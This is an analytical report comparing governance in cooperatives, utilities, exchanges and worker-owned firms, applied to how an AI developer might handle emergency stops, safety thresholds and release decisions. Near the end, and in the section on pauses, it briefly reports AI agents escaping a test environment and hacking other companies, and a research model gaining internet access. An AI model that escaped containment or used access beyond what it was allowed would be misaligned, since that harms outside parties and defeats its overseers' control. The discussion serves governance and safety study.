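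Results varied similarly among retail cooperatives. Myners notes that tightly centralized ones succeeded in Switzerland but failed in Germany and Austria, while looser federations did well in Finland and Norway but failed in France and Belgium. TVO was selected as an example of success, so it calls for the same caution as the failures.

Credit unions have continued to lose money on concentrated bets since the crisis. GAO's *National Credit Union Administration* (2021), a later audit with the same title, attributes a jump in insurance losses in 2018 largely to three credit unions that had lent heavily against taxi medallions, the permits needed to operate a cab in some cities. The value of the medallions had collapsed.

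The history of corporate credit unions suggests that a limit on risk offers little protection if the people it restrains can raise it. U.S. Central loosened its written limit twice in one year, each time because it had become inconvenient. In 2010 the NCUA banned corporate credit unions from buying privately issued mortgage securities, which took the decision away from their boards. An AI cooperative could require an outside body or a large majority of its members to approve any change to its safety thresholds. Member approval would be the weaker safeguard, because members who wanted the next model could vote to loosen the limit.

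## Who votes in member-run organizations, and how fast they decide

Requiring member approval protects a safety limit only if members vote and managers have not already chosen the candidates and proposals on the ballot. The roughly 900 rural electric cooperatives in the United States are a good test, because they all elect their boards and most of their customers cannot buy power from anyone else, so they have to rely on voting to influence the cooperative.

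### How many members vote

The Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *Just How Democratic are Rural Electric Cooperatives?* (2016) used voting data from the U.S. Department of Agriculture for 2006 to 2011. In more than 70 percent of the cooperatives, fewer than 10 percent of members voted for the board. Turnout was typically 20 to 30 percent in small, remote cooperatives and often below 5 percent in those around big cities. Kauai's cooperative in Hawaii had one of the highest rates in the country, averaging 31 percent, while Jackson Energy in Kentucky averaged just under 3 percent.

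Citizens Electric in Missouri regularly reported turnout above 90 percent, probably because of an unusual rule. A committee chosen by the board votes for any member who doesn't return a ballot that year but has ever signed a proxy, which lets someone else cast their vote. The cooperative's turnout, the highest in the data, is therefore poor evidence that its members are interested.

Figures for credit unions alone are scarce. The Institute, citing research by the Filene Research Institute, which studies credit unions, and others, puts turnout in cooperatives worldwide at 1 to 5 percent. Kenkel's *How Democratic is Your Cooperative?* gives an average of slightly over 6 percent for cooperatives, compared with about 21 percent in American city elections and 13 percent among stockholders. The comparison with stockholders makes cooperatives look better than it should, because shareholders have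 votes in proportion to their shares and the large funds that own much of the stock market usually vote. A listed company can therefore receive votes for most of its stock even when millions of its shareholders don't vote.

Low turnout may mean that members are satisfied, or that they feel powerless or unable to judge the candidates. When critics accused the board of a Mississippi Delta cooperative of excluding Black members, its manager argued that "the fact that people don't come out is a vote of confidence", according to Southern Changes' *A Question of Power*. Jan TenBruggencate, who chaired Kauai's board, called that belief convenient for directors and suggested the other two explanations. He also noticed that turnout jumps when electricity prices are high. Members of an AI cooperative would probably also turn out in greater numbers if prices rose or a model refused too many requests,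 but they might not react to a shortened safety test, which would not appear on their bills.

### How boards keep their seats

When few members vote, a small organized group can win, and employees are often the best-organized group. *Electric Co-operatives* (Cooper, 2008) describes a Tennessee law that sets the quorum for an annual meeting at 100 members or 2 percent of the membership, whichever is fewer. The quorum can fall to 51 once the meeting has begun. The median cooperative had about 12,000 customers and the median ratio was one employee to 276 customers, so a typical cooperative might have 43 employees. If all of them were members and came to a meeting of 80 people, they could choose the directors who supervise their managers.

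Proxies can have the same effect on a larger scale. In 2009 Randy Wilson, a folk musician, became the first person in Jackson Energy's 71 years to run against a sitting director. Less than 2 percent of the members had come to vote, and he lost by 740 votes to 151. The cooperative had collected hundreds of proxies and handed them to members at the meeting to use as they saw fit. It banned proxies soon afterward, and in 2013 a newcomer defeated an incumbent.

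Cooper wrote that cooperatives usually ban proxy voting, but Smith (2026), in *Empowering the Energy Transition in Rural Electric Cooperatives*, finds that many still rely on it. Cooper points out that without proxies it is nearly impossible to gather enough members to approve a merger. Smith proposes letting members vote by mail, so they don't have to travel or have someone else vote for them.

Boards can also control who runs. In many cooperatives the directors appoint a nominating committee, and in some, candidates need its approval to get on the ballot. Others accept petitions, requiring from 15 signatures at one Wisconsin cooperative to 250 or more elsewhere. Organizers told Smith that a South Carolina cooperative kept a woman off the ballot in 2025 because she had supposedly paid one bill a day late. Middle Georgia EMC serves seven counties but holds its election at a single church,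 for 90 minutes midweek. All three directors up for election there in 2025 won unopposed.

An AI developer with 100 million user-members would have too few employees to swing a vote by attending the meeting. But if 3 percent of members voted and the managers held proxies from another 4 percent, the managers could outvote them every time. Online voting would make it easy for members to take part, but also to give the board a permanent proxy by ticking a box.

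### Pedernales

Pedernales Electric Cooperative, near Austin, Texas, is the largest electric cooperative in the United States. It had about 225,000 members in 2008, when Congress held a hearing on how its managers had spent the members' money. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Governance and Financial Accountability of Rural Electric Cooperatives* (2009) reports that the general manager, Bennie Fuelberg, received more than $1 million in 2007. The board's president, Bud Burnett, drew $190,000 a year as an employee with no real duties. Over five years, Fuelberg and the directors spent $700,000 on luxury hotels, expensive restaurants, chocolates and Celine Dion tickets.

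Members could not vote the directors out. The directors chose the nominating committee, sometimes from their own families, and the committee put one name on the ballot for each seat. Members who signed over their proxies could win prizes, including televisions. All 17 directors, 10 of whom had only an advisory role, had first joined the board by appointment. Nobody had beaten the official candidates for at least 30 years.

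Most members had no reason to suspect anything. The power was reliable, and the market research firm J.D. Power ranked Pedernales first in the country for customer service. The $700,000 came to about $3 per member. Carlos Higgins, a member for 34 years, told Congress that he and his wife had been completely satisfied with the service and the rates. An AI developer could likewise have excellent products and happy users while nobody watched its board.

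The managers' downfall began in January 2007, when the *San Antonio Express-News* reported the directors' pay, which it had found in the public tax return that tax-exempt organizations must file. Some members organized and proposed three candidates in March, but the committee renominated the incumbents. The members sued in May. In November, after lawyers had questioned the managers and directors under oath, Fuelberg and Burnett announced their retirement and the board opened up nominations. In June 2008, 58 candidates ran for five seats, and more than 30,000 members, or about 13 percent, voted. Pedernales also opened its board meetings to members and later abolished proxy voting. According to Smith, the scandal led to several prison sentences.

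Juan Garza, who replaced Fuelberg, told Congress that member control had worked, but it took 17 months and the help of at least three newspapers, two state legislators and a lawsuit that cost $4 million, of which the members paid $1.6 million. Higgins complained that the settlement forgave misconduct that nobody had yet uncovered, and that the bylaws still let the board reverse the reforms. Without the tax form, the members might not have known where to start. Members of an AI developer would need something similar, such as test results and accident reports that managers had to publish whether or not anyone asked.

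### Cooper's critique and the industry's reply

Jim Cooper, then a congressman from Tennessee whose father had helped start an electric cooperative, did not think Pedernales was unusual. An Alabama cooperative had gone 38 years without a board election. Another, near Fort Worth, went bankrupt after borrowing $1 billion to buy a hotel, a golf course and a shopping mall. Cooperatives held $31 billion that belonged to their members, most of whom did not know they owned anything. Cooper concluded that managers and employees had often become the real owners.

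Cooper also reported that cooperatives charged 9 percent more on average than neighboring investor-owned utilities. This is weak evidence of bad management, because cooperatives have about seven customers per mile of line, compared with 35 for investor-owned utilities. His point about mergers is stronger. The cooperatives' own trade association had estimated that merging small cooperatives could save each member about $220 a year. Few merged, and he noted that one of the two general managers usually loses their job in a merger.

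Glenn English, the association's chief executive, replied at the same hearing that members had elected more than 3,000 new directors in recent years, out of about 7,400 nationwide (English 2008, *Statement of NRECA*). Median pay for a director was $9,304 a year, far lower than at investor-owned utilities. Cooperatives also published tax returns, and customers rated them more highly than other kinds of utility. In a survey, 95 percent of the cooperatives that responded had paid members their share of past surpluses or planned to.

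English shows that Pedernales was not typical in how much it paid its directors. His evidence on elections is less convincing. New directors may replace people who died or retired, and Pedernales had also brought in new directors at some point. Only 57 percent of cooperatives answered the survey, and those that had treated their members badly had the least reason to respond. Customer satisfaction doesn't prove accountability either, as Pedernales shows.

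Better elections would not necessarily make cooperatives more careful about external harm. *Re-Member-ing the Electric Cooperative* (Farrell, Grimley and Stumo-Langer, 2016) put coal's share of cooperatives' electricity generation at about 75 percent, compared with 32 percent for the whole American power industry. Smith blames unaccountable boards, but federal policy in the 1970s and decades-long contracts also tied cooperatives to coal. When Wilson campaigned in Kentucky for energy efficiency and solar power, voters talked about "that damned electric bill" and did not mention the environment. The reformed board at Pedernales set a goal of 30 percent renewable power capacity by 2020, but its more conservative members blocked rebates for renewable energy.

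The Groundwork Center, a nonprofit, notes that cooperative boards in northern Michigan now decide on power for data centers, often after elections in which fewer than 10 percent of members voted.

### Members who disagree: PJM and the data centers

Turnout is less of a problem when members are companies with money at stake, but these members may be unable to agree. PJM Interconnection runs the power grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. Its members, about a thousand in all, include power plants, utilities, traders and large customers. They have votes but no claim on a surplus, so PJM is an example of decision-making by members but not of ownership by them.

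In 2025 PJM expected peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts by 2030, about 30 of them from data centers. Demand could outgrow the power supply. On August 8 the board opened an accelerated process to write rules for connecting large new customers. On November 19 the members voted on 12 proposals, and none reached the required two-thirds.

PJM sorts its members into five sectors with equal weight. If *s* is the fraction of a sector's voters in favor, a proposal passes when

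(*s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ + *s*₄ + *s*₅) / 5 ≥ 2/3

Suppose support in the five sectors is 90, 80, 70, 50 and 30 percent. The average is 64 percent, so the proposal fails even though three sectors strongly favor it. Any two sectors that vote solidly against a proposal can block it, because the other three can raise the average to at most 60 percent. The rule keeps the sector with the most members from dominating, but it makes deadlock likely when the issue is who should pay.

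The vote was only advisory, so the deadlock did not stop PJM from acting. On January 16, 2026, 161 days after the process began, the board announced its own plan. Data centers that did not bring their own power supply would have to accept earlier cuts when power ran short, and PJM would arrange for extra generation. The White House and governors from the region published demands the same day. PJM's directors are not allowed to have ties to its members, but the members elect them. In May 2025 the members had refused to re-elect two directors, including the chair.

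This arrangement would be reasonable for an AI cooperative. Members could advise on a difficult question, let an independent board settle it, and later remove directors who had settled it badly. But even the accelerated schedule took 161 days, and the old rules applied in the meantime. Similarly, if an AI developer's members deadlocked over withdrawing a model, it would stay on sale.

### Leaving member ownership

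Members of stock exchanges have several times slowed a decision because it threatened their income. The London Stock Exchange, which then belonged to its member firms, spent years designing Taurus, a system to replace paper share certificates. Brokers, banks and registrars each wanted it to preserve their part of the business, and the design became more complicated with every compromise. The exchange abandoned Taurus in March 1993, after spending about £75 million. The Bank of England took over and had a simpler system running in 1996.

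Many members of the New York Stock Exchange earned their living by trading face to face on the floor, but electronic rivals were faster and cheaper. In April 2005 the exchange announced a merger with one of those rivals, Archipelago, that would turn the exchange into a listed company. Its leaders argued that it needed better technology, as well as shares it could use to buy other exchanges. Members approved the merger that December, and it took effect on March 7, 2006, almost 11 months after the announcement.

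Members had a financial reason to convert, as well as speed. The price of a seat on the exchange rose from about $1 million in early 2005 to $4 million in December. As with the American thrifts, conversion let members cash in value that earlier members had helped to build. The exchange's history therefore supports the claim that member ownership delayed electronic trading, but it does not show that members gave up control mainly to decide faster.

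Thousands of competing banks owned Visa and set some of its fees together, which exposed them to antitrust lawsuits. In October 2006, Visa announced that it would become one company with independent directors, partly because of that risk and partly because it hoped to bring out new products faster than it could as a group of regional associations. It reorganized a year later, sold shares to the public in March 2008 and set aside $3 billion of the proceeds for lawsuits. An AI laboratory owned by competing technology companies could face similar lawsuits if its owners agreed on prices or launch dates, even if they agreed to delay a launch for safety.

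### Swift after the Bangladesh Bank theft

Swift, the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions, is still a cooperative. In early February 2016, thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and used its Swift connection to request transfers of $951 million from its account in New York. They stole $81 million. The thieves had not broken into Swift's network, and Swift at first stressed that each bank was responsible for securing its own computers.

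Swift issued a software update on April 25, about 80 days after the theft, and announced a security program in late May. In September it said it would make a set of security controls compulsory. Banks had until the end of 2017, nearly two years after the theft, to report whether they complied. By then 89 percent had reported, and they accounted for almost all the traffic. If a bank fell short, Swift planned to report it to its regulators.

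Swift did not need a vote of its roughly 11,000 users for any of this, so member voting did not cause the delay. A shareholder-owned network would also have needed time to get thousands of banks to secure their computers. Members' failure to share information with their own cooperative was a bigger problem. Thieves had used the same method to steal about $12 million from Banco del Austro, in Ecuador, in January 2015, but Swift said nobody had told it. If companies that jointly owned an AI developer hid misuse of its models to protect their reputations, the developer could not warn the other owners. Membership rules could require owners to report misuse within a day.

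A mutual can also move quickly by leaving its members out of a decision. In March 2024 Nationwide, Britain's largest building society, agreed to buy the bank Virgin Money for about £2.9 billion. Virgin Money's shareholders voted on the sale, but Nationwide's 16 million members did not. Nationwide had completed the purchase by October.

### How fast an AI developer has to be

Leading AI developers repeatedly paused parts of their work in the summer and fall of 2026. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, its first pause in any AI development over safety concerns, according to Fortune (2026). It had found that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported a partial pause at Anthropic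 two weeks later. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company now runs its frontier training without live internet access and can use a central system to stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to decide to give the order, which could be much longer.

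| Decision | Who made it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: stop a model's output | Staff with authority to halt it | Up to 35 seconds after the order |
| Swift: first security update | Managers | About 80 days after the theft |
| PJM: plan for data centers | Board, after an advisory vote | 161 days after the process began |
| New York Stock Exchange: conversion | Members | Almost 11 months after the announcement |
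| Pedernales: first open election | Members, after a lawsuit | 17 months after the first news report |

The times in the table start from different events, but they differ by enough to rule out a member vote on an emergency stop. Even a board may be too slow. Electric cooperative boards typically meet once a month, so a problem that arises at a random moment waits on average about 15 days for the next regular meeting, longer than OpenAI's entire 11-day pause in September. Boards can call special meetings, but a model that is breaking into other computers may do damage before the directors can meet.

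### What members need to vote on

Emergency stops should not need a vote. Whoever is on duty should be able to halt a model, and members should learn afterward what happened. An unnecessary stop usually wastes money and time, but it can be dangerous if hospitals or power companies depend on the model. Restarting is less urgent, so it could require approval from someone outside the team that wants to resume work. For example, an independent safety committee could have a few days to review the fix before training resumes.

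Release decisions allow more time, but a vote of all members is still a poor way to make them. Members would need to see the test results, and describing exactly how a model could attack a bank might help someone do it. Few would have the expertise to judge the tests, and most would benefit from an early launch. A small panel can read confidential evidence and be held accountable for its decision. OpenAI has a panel of four, led by Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, that can halt a release it finds unsafe, according to Fortune (2025). A cooperative could give its members the power to elect or confirm such a panel and to dismiss it.

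Members do need to vote on policy changes, such as how much risk is acceptable, who may order a stop and what managers must disclose. The Preparedness Framework shows why, since it committed OpenAI to halting development of any model that reached the Critical level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI could then act without first arguing over whether such a model justified a pause. But the commitment was voluntary, and OpenAI itself judged whether a model had reached that level. Fortune (2026) reported on July 25, more than three weeks before OpenAI announced its first pause, that safety experts thought the company's models might already have reached it.

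OpenAI can also rewrite the rule. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework, most of which dated from 2023. A revision may be sensible after three years of rapid progress, but U.S. Central's managers also had reasons each time they raised their limit on mortgage securities. In a cooperative, the board could tighten a safety rule immediately but would need the members' consent to loosen it, since a policy that lasts three years can wait three months for a vote.

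This division of powers would give members a say over risk without asking them to run daily operations, but it would still depend on turnout. If only 3 percent of members voted, a majority of them could loosen a rule that the other members didn't know existed. Requiring a minimum turnout as well as a large majority would help, because low turnout would then leave the stricter rule in place.

### Emergency powers in practice

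The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, is a nonprofit with members from across the electricity industry. Early on February 15, 2021, so many power plants failed in a winter storm that the grid came within five minutes of a collapse that could have left the state without power for weeks. Control-room staff ordered utilities to cut off customers without consulting members or directors, and the grid survived. This is good evidence that a member organization can delegate an emergency decision. However, more than 200 people died in the storm, and the cuts lasted for days because emergency powers could not make up for years of poor preparation for cold weather.

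Staff may also have the authority to act and not use it. On August 14, 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio spread to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The official inquiry found that operators at FirstEnergy, a shareholder-owned utility, could probably have contained it by cutting off some customers around Cleveland and Akron. It recommended protecting operators who make such cuts from lawsuits and retaliation. An engineer who stops a costly training run would need the same protection, especially after a false alarm.

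### Expert directors

The evidence on expert directors is mixed. The Co-operative Bank's near-collapse exposed how little the elected directors of its parent, the Co-operative Group, knew about banking. The Group's members then voted in August 2014 for a board with a majority of independent professionals. The Group had lost £2.5 billion in 2013 and returned to profit in 2014, but little of the recovery was due to the new directors, because it began before most of them arrived and the Group had sold several businesses.

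PJM's independent directors made a decision that its members could not make. At the New York Stock Exchange, however, an independent board may have weakened member ownership. In November 2003, after an outcry over the chief executive's pay of about $140 million, the exchange's members approved a smaller board without ties to the securities industry. Seventeen months later, the exchange announced the merger that ended member ownership. Expert directors may reasonably conclude that a cooperative should become an ordinary company, so the members should keep the power to convert it.

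Formal authority also has little effect if a board cannot withstand pressure. OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive in November 2023 and reinstated him within days.

### Members chosen by lot

A cooperative could also invite a random sample of members to study a question for several days and then vote. Such a sample can represent the membership better than a much larger group of volunteers. With 200 people chosen at random, the result will usually be within about 7 percentage points of how all members would have voted after the same preparation. An election with 3 percent turnout at Pedernales would have had 6,750 voters, but they might have been mostly employees and people with a grievance. In practice, no sample is perfectly random because some people will decline to serve.

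Most of the evidence on randomly selected assemblies comes from governments. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, made up of 99 randomly selected people and a judge, discussed abortion from November 2016 to April 2017 and recommended ending the constitutional ban. Voters agreed in May 2018, by 66 to 34 percent. An assembly in British Columbia proposed a new voting system in 2004, which later won 58 percent of the vote in a referendum that required 60. Both assemblies made clear recommendations on difficult subjects, but they took months, so the method suits policy changes and not emergencies or most model releases.

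Between 1996 and 1998, eight Texas electricity companies each held something closer to an assembly of cooperative members, inviting a random sample of customers to spend a weekend questioning experts about where their power should come from. On average, the share of participants willing to pay more each month for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 percent. The companies then invested in wind power, and in 1999 the state began to require renewable energy.

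The customers were offering to spend their own money on something that would also benefit people who bought power elsewhere. This is some of the best evidence that ordinary members will take harm to outsiders into account once they have had time to think about it. But the extra cost was only a few dollars a month, and people can be more generous in a discussion than when they have to pay. The companies also remained free to ignore the advice.

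An AI cooperative could make its assembly's vote binding on any proposal to loosen a safety rule. It would have to keep managers from choosing the experts and writing the briefing papers, or the managers could steer the assembly as easily as the directors at Pedernales steered their nominating committee. It could also draw some participants from people who had never used its models, which an ordinary member election cannot do.

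## Workers as owners: safety records and the behavior of AI staff

An AI developer's staff know more about its dangers than a random sample of members could learn in a few days. They run the tests and are often the first to see a safeguard fail. If worker control made dangerous work safer, a worker-owned developer would have an advantage over a user-owned one. Some of the best evidence comes from plywood mills and coal mines, because researchers could compare workplaces that did the same dangerous work under different kinds of control.

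### Plywood cooperatives

For much of the 20th century, workers owned some of the plywood mills in the American Pacific Northwest. *Safety, Productivity and the Social Relations in Production* (Grunberg, 1986) compared ten of these cooperatives with four conventional firms and found that the cooperatives had worse records on both productivity and safety.

Grunberg thinks the difference in accidents comes from how the mills reported them. Cooperatives tended to report too many and conventional firms too few. Suppose a cooperative has 10 accidents per 100 workers and reports 11, because it counts some trivial ones, while a conventional mill has 12 and reports 8. The cooperative is safer, but its official accident rate is 38 percent higher.

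He also blames the cooperatives' growing use of hired non-members. The summary in the Workplace Change Project's *Publications* describes the result as an uneasy hybrid of cooperative and ordinary employment that may have caused more accidents. An AI cooperative could develop the same problem if its engineers were members but the contractors it hired to label data and read disturbing output were not.

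A later survey casts doubt on the reporting explanation. Grunberg, Moore and Greenberg (1996), in *The Relationship of Employee Ownership and Participation to Workplace Safety*, used answers from 1,285 workers at four kinds of wood-products firms: cooperatives, firms with employee stock ownership plans (ESOPs, trusts that hold company stock for the staff), and conventional firms with and without unions. The cooperatives and ESOP firms did no better than the conventional ones on some measures of safety and worse on others. Managers hiding accidents from regulators could not have caused this result, because the answers came from workers. Members and hired workers may still have disagreed about what counts as an injury.

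Grunberg and his coauthors point to the employee-owned firms' precarious finances. A mill that is short of money may put off repairs, and its owners may accept the danger because they would lose both their jobs and their savings if it closed. Kardas (1997), in *Employee Ownership, Participation and Workplace Safety*, questioned the study's assumptions and warned against treating employee ownership as proof that workers take much part in decisions. Still, the evidence from the mills does not support the idea that worker ownership by itself makes a firm safer. A worker-owned AI laboratory would probably be short of capital too, and could skimp on testing as a result.

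### Coal miners with a voice but no shares

Some unionized miners have more direct power over safety than most shareholders do, even though they don't own a share of the mine. The United Mine Workers of America has safety committees at individual mines that do their own inspections and accompany government inspectors. The union's contract with coal operators allows a committee to shut down a hazardous section of the mine in extreme cases.

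Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, studied 2,645 underground mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010. Her main estimates compare union mines with non-union mines after controlling for such things as size, age, productivity and past safety violations:

| Outcome | Difference at union mines |
|---|---|
| Non-traumatic injuries, such as repetitive strain | 35 percent more |
| All reported injuries | 15 percent more |
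| Traumatic injuries, such as fractures and amputations | 24 percent fewer |
| Deaths | 65 percent fewer |

The pattern suggests that union miners report more of their injuries but have fewer serious accidents. An amputation is hard to hide and a death almost impossible, but a miner who fears his boss can keep quiet about a sore back. Anyone who counted only total reported injuries would conclude that unions made mines more dangerous. The pattern makes Grunberg's explanation for the plywood mills more believable, although Morantz's data cannot confirm it. Counting reported incidents would be an equally poor way to compare AI developers, because the one whose staff felt free to report problems might look the worst.

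Only 75 of the 353 deaths occurred at union mines, so the effect on deaths is uncertain, with a plausible range of 29 to 83 percent. The range for traumatic injuries is narrower, from 14 to 32 percent. Union miners may also have been more experienced, which Morantz could not measure. But earlier research suggests that dangerous mines are more likely to unionize, which would make her estimates too low.

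Among the largest quarter of mines, union mines had 30 percent fewer traumatic injuries than nonunion mines, but among the smallest quarter they had no clear advantage. Morantz suggests that unions in small mines may struggle to keep an active safety committee or send someone on every inspection. If so, much of the safety benefit of unions comes from giving particular workers the time and authority to look for hazards.

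An investor-owned AI developer could set up a similar committee, elected by staff and able to halt a training run. Its staff would probably need to organize to get one. The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?* notes that no major American technology company had a certified union until 2022.

### Shares without control

Newer evidence on employee stock is more favorable than the plywood studies. Palis and Kruse (2024), in *Establishments Which Adopt ESOPs Generally Become Safer Over Time*, compared about 41,000 American workplaces that had ESOPs with 212,000 that did not. The ESOP workplaces had 9 to 13 percent fewer reported injuries and illnesses, after controls for industry, size and unionization. Among 374 companies that adopted an ESOP between 2016 and 2019, injuries fell significantly in the second year.

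These results are preliminary and reveal little about worker control. Five large companies, including Walmart and Target, account for 44 percent of the ESOP workplaces, and employees do not run these companies. Staff who own stock might also underreport injuries to protect the company.

*Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety* (2025) helps with that last doubt. It found that giving ordinary employees options, which are rights to buy stock at a set price, led to fewer injuries. Part of the evidence comes from a change in accounting rules that made companies record options as an expense, which gave them a reason to grant fewer. The study attributes the improvement to lower staff turnover and better cooperation, and rules out the possibility that employees with options were just less willing to report hazards. But these were hazards to the employees themselves. An engineer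 who would report a fire risk in her own office might be slower to report a model flaw that threatened only strangers, when reporting it could delay a stock sale.

### When the hazard falls on other people

The mining results may not apply to AI developers. A miner who insists on stronger roof supports may save his own life, but most of the people a dangerous AI model could hurt do not work for its developer. Research on pollution is more relevant, because factory workers bear some of that harm along with people outside the factory.

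Schauf and Schoonjans (2022), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, studied toxic waste at American factories before and after 605 union elections. They compared factories where the union narrowly won with those where it narrowly lost. Such close results are largely a matter of chance, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. Over the next three years, the change in on-site toxic releases was 14.7 percentage points higher where the union had won, and the change in on-site recycling and other waste treatment was 59.3 points lower.

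Treating toxic waste is dangerous, so workers can protect themselves by doing less of it, but more of the waste then ends up in the air, water and soil. Unionized factories reduced their treatment of toxic waste, and Schauf and Schoonjans found no evidence that higher output or a shortage of money explained the reduction. They also did more to avoid creating waste and had fewer catastrophic releases, but the improvements did not fully offset the reduction in treatment. Schoonjans (2025) reports in *Better Safe than Sorry?* that air quality became substantially worse within five miles of the factories. Treatment fell more for less toxic chemicals, so workers may have been less willing to shift the danger to others when it was severe.

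AI staff could face a similar choice. Reviewing violent or sexual output can harm the reviewers. A worker-owned developer might protect them by cutting back human review, but the public would then see more of the output they would have caught.

German employees can elect a works council, which has legal rights to information and a say in workplace decisions. *Works Councils and Environmental Investment* (Askildsen, Jirjahn and Smith, 2002) studied factories in Lower Saxony between 1993 and 1996. Factories with a council were more likely to invest in reducing hazards at the site and pollution nearby, especially where the council was active in environmental matters. But councils generally had little effect on investments that reduced harm farther away.

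The two studies had different findings about pollution near the factory, perhaps because the German measures did not require workers to handle more waste. Neither study gives much reason to expect workers to protect distant strangers. Greenberg's earlier research on the plywood cooperatives, which the Workplace Change Project summarizes, is also discouraging. The cooperatives' members were more involved in their communities than other workers, but not more "public spirited" in politics.

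Some AI researchers think that advanced AI, unlike factory pollution, could kill everyone, including the developers' own staff. This gives staff a personal reason for caution, but it may not be strong enough. Suppose a delay would lower everyone's risk of death by one in a thousand. An engineer who would pay $10,000 for that reduction would still vote against the delay if it cost her $50,000 in stock. If the world's 8 billion people would pay an average of $100 each, the delay would be worth $800 billion to them.

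### Huawei

The Chinese technology company Huawei makes AI chips, trains its own models and calls itself employee-owned. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, holds about 1 percent of the parent company, and a trade union committee holds the other 99 percent. Employees have "virtual shares", which The China Project's *Who owns Huawei?* describes as a contractual right to part of the profits. Staff generally must give them up when they leave. More than 100,000 current and retired employees take part. They vote in proportion to their shares for 115 representatives, who elect the board.

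*Who Owns Huawei?* (Balding and Clarke, 2019) argues that employees neither own nor control the company. Members of a Chinese trade union have no right to its assets, and Balding and Clarke could not find out who sat on the union's committee or who chose them. They wrote that if the committee worked like other Chinese unions, which answer to the state, Huawei might be "effectively state-owned". Clarke later conceded that this was hypothetical, since it assumed the union really exercised the owner's rights.

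Huawei called a press conference to rebut the paper, Li Tao reported in the *South China Morning Post*. The company said its employees controlled it through their virtual shares, according to The New Economy's *Huawei denies claims it is owned by the Chinese Government*. But Jiang Xisheng, the board's chief secretary, acknowledged that employees do not directly hold the company's shares. Chinese law allows a limited liability company no more than 50 registered shareholders, and Huawei says it uses the union to get around that limit.

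The legal dispute is about whether the union holds the stock for itself or for the staff. A paper discussed in Pekingnology's *Who Really Owns Huawei?* argues that the union holds it for the staff, citing an opinion of China's highest court that a registered shareholder is not always the real one. Pekingnology also published an apparent reply by Balding, who objected that Chinese courts have regularly ruled against employees who claimed to own actual shares.

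Huawei's employees therefore have a real claim on profits and, by the company's account, a vote, but their control over the company is much less certain. Ren can veto some major decisions, and employees who cannot enforce shareholders' rights in court would find it hard to challenge the board. Huawei has spent more than a fifth of its revenue on research in recent years. This is evidence against the prediction that worker-owners neglect long-term projects only if employees influenced the budget, and Ren and a small group of executives may have set it without them.

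Virtual shares also penalize an employee who resigns in protest, as membership does in Kremer's theory of cooperatives.

### What AI staff have asked for

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading American AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automating AI research could make systems advance faster than people could understand or control them, and asked the U.S. government to back international work on technical tools and rules that would let the world control the pace of automated AI development. The statement had 1,324 signatures by August 2, according to Willison (2026).

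A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories were asking for protection against dangers that would fall largely on outsiders, which goes beyond what the factory studies suggest workers would do.

But the signatories risked little by signing. The statement contained no request for any company to slow down, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They were not defying their employers either. Anthropic's chief executive signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and OpenAI issued a supportive statement (reproduced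 in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories were also self-selected. If 20,000 people had been eligible to sign, 1,324 would be less than 7 percent, so the statement cannot show how a vote of all staff would turn out.

Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed another letter, urging their companies to resist pressure from the U.S. military to loosen limits on its use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Doing so could cost the companies money. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take its place. This letter is better evidence that some staff will put outsiders ahead of revenue, but the signatories are a small minority, since Google's parent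 company alone has more than 180,000 employees.

### What staff stand to gain

AI staff often hold stock in their employer, and it can be worth far more than their salaries. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation, up from $157 billion a year earlier. Ignoring dilution by new shares, stock worth $1 million at the earlier valuation would have been worth about $3.2 million at the sale.

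Such gains help explain why staff might support a slowdown for the whole industry but not for their own company. Suppose an engineer owns $4 million of stock and would give up $300,000 to make AI development safer. If her company alone waits six months, it loses customers and her stock falls by 20 percent, which costs her $800,000. If every developer waits, her stock falls by only 5 percent, which costs her $200,000. She would vote for the industry-wide delay but against one at her company alone. *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools that would make an industry-wide delay possible. Worker ownership would not remove the pressure from rivals, and could increase it if staff had even more of their wealth in one company.

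The economist Luigi Zingales has compared OpenAI to a worker-controlled firm. The best evidence for this comparison is from November 2023, when nearly all its staff threatened to leave and the board reinstated the chief executive it had dismissed. The staff had a large financial interest in the outcome, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. They may also have believed that the board was wrong, and the episode does not show how much each motive mattered.

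OpenAI does not fit Hansmann's definition of a worker-owned firm, because its staff have no formal right to choose the board. After the October 2025 restructuring, current and former employees and investors other than Microsoft together held about 47 percent of the stock, so employees did not have a majority either. Their power comes from being hard to replace. In 2023 they used it to support a chief executive whom Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, also supported. A better test of worker control would be a dispute in which staff opposed both managers and investors. The letter about military contracts came closer, but staff who controlled the company could have voted on the contracts instead of signing a petition.

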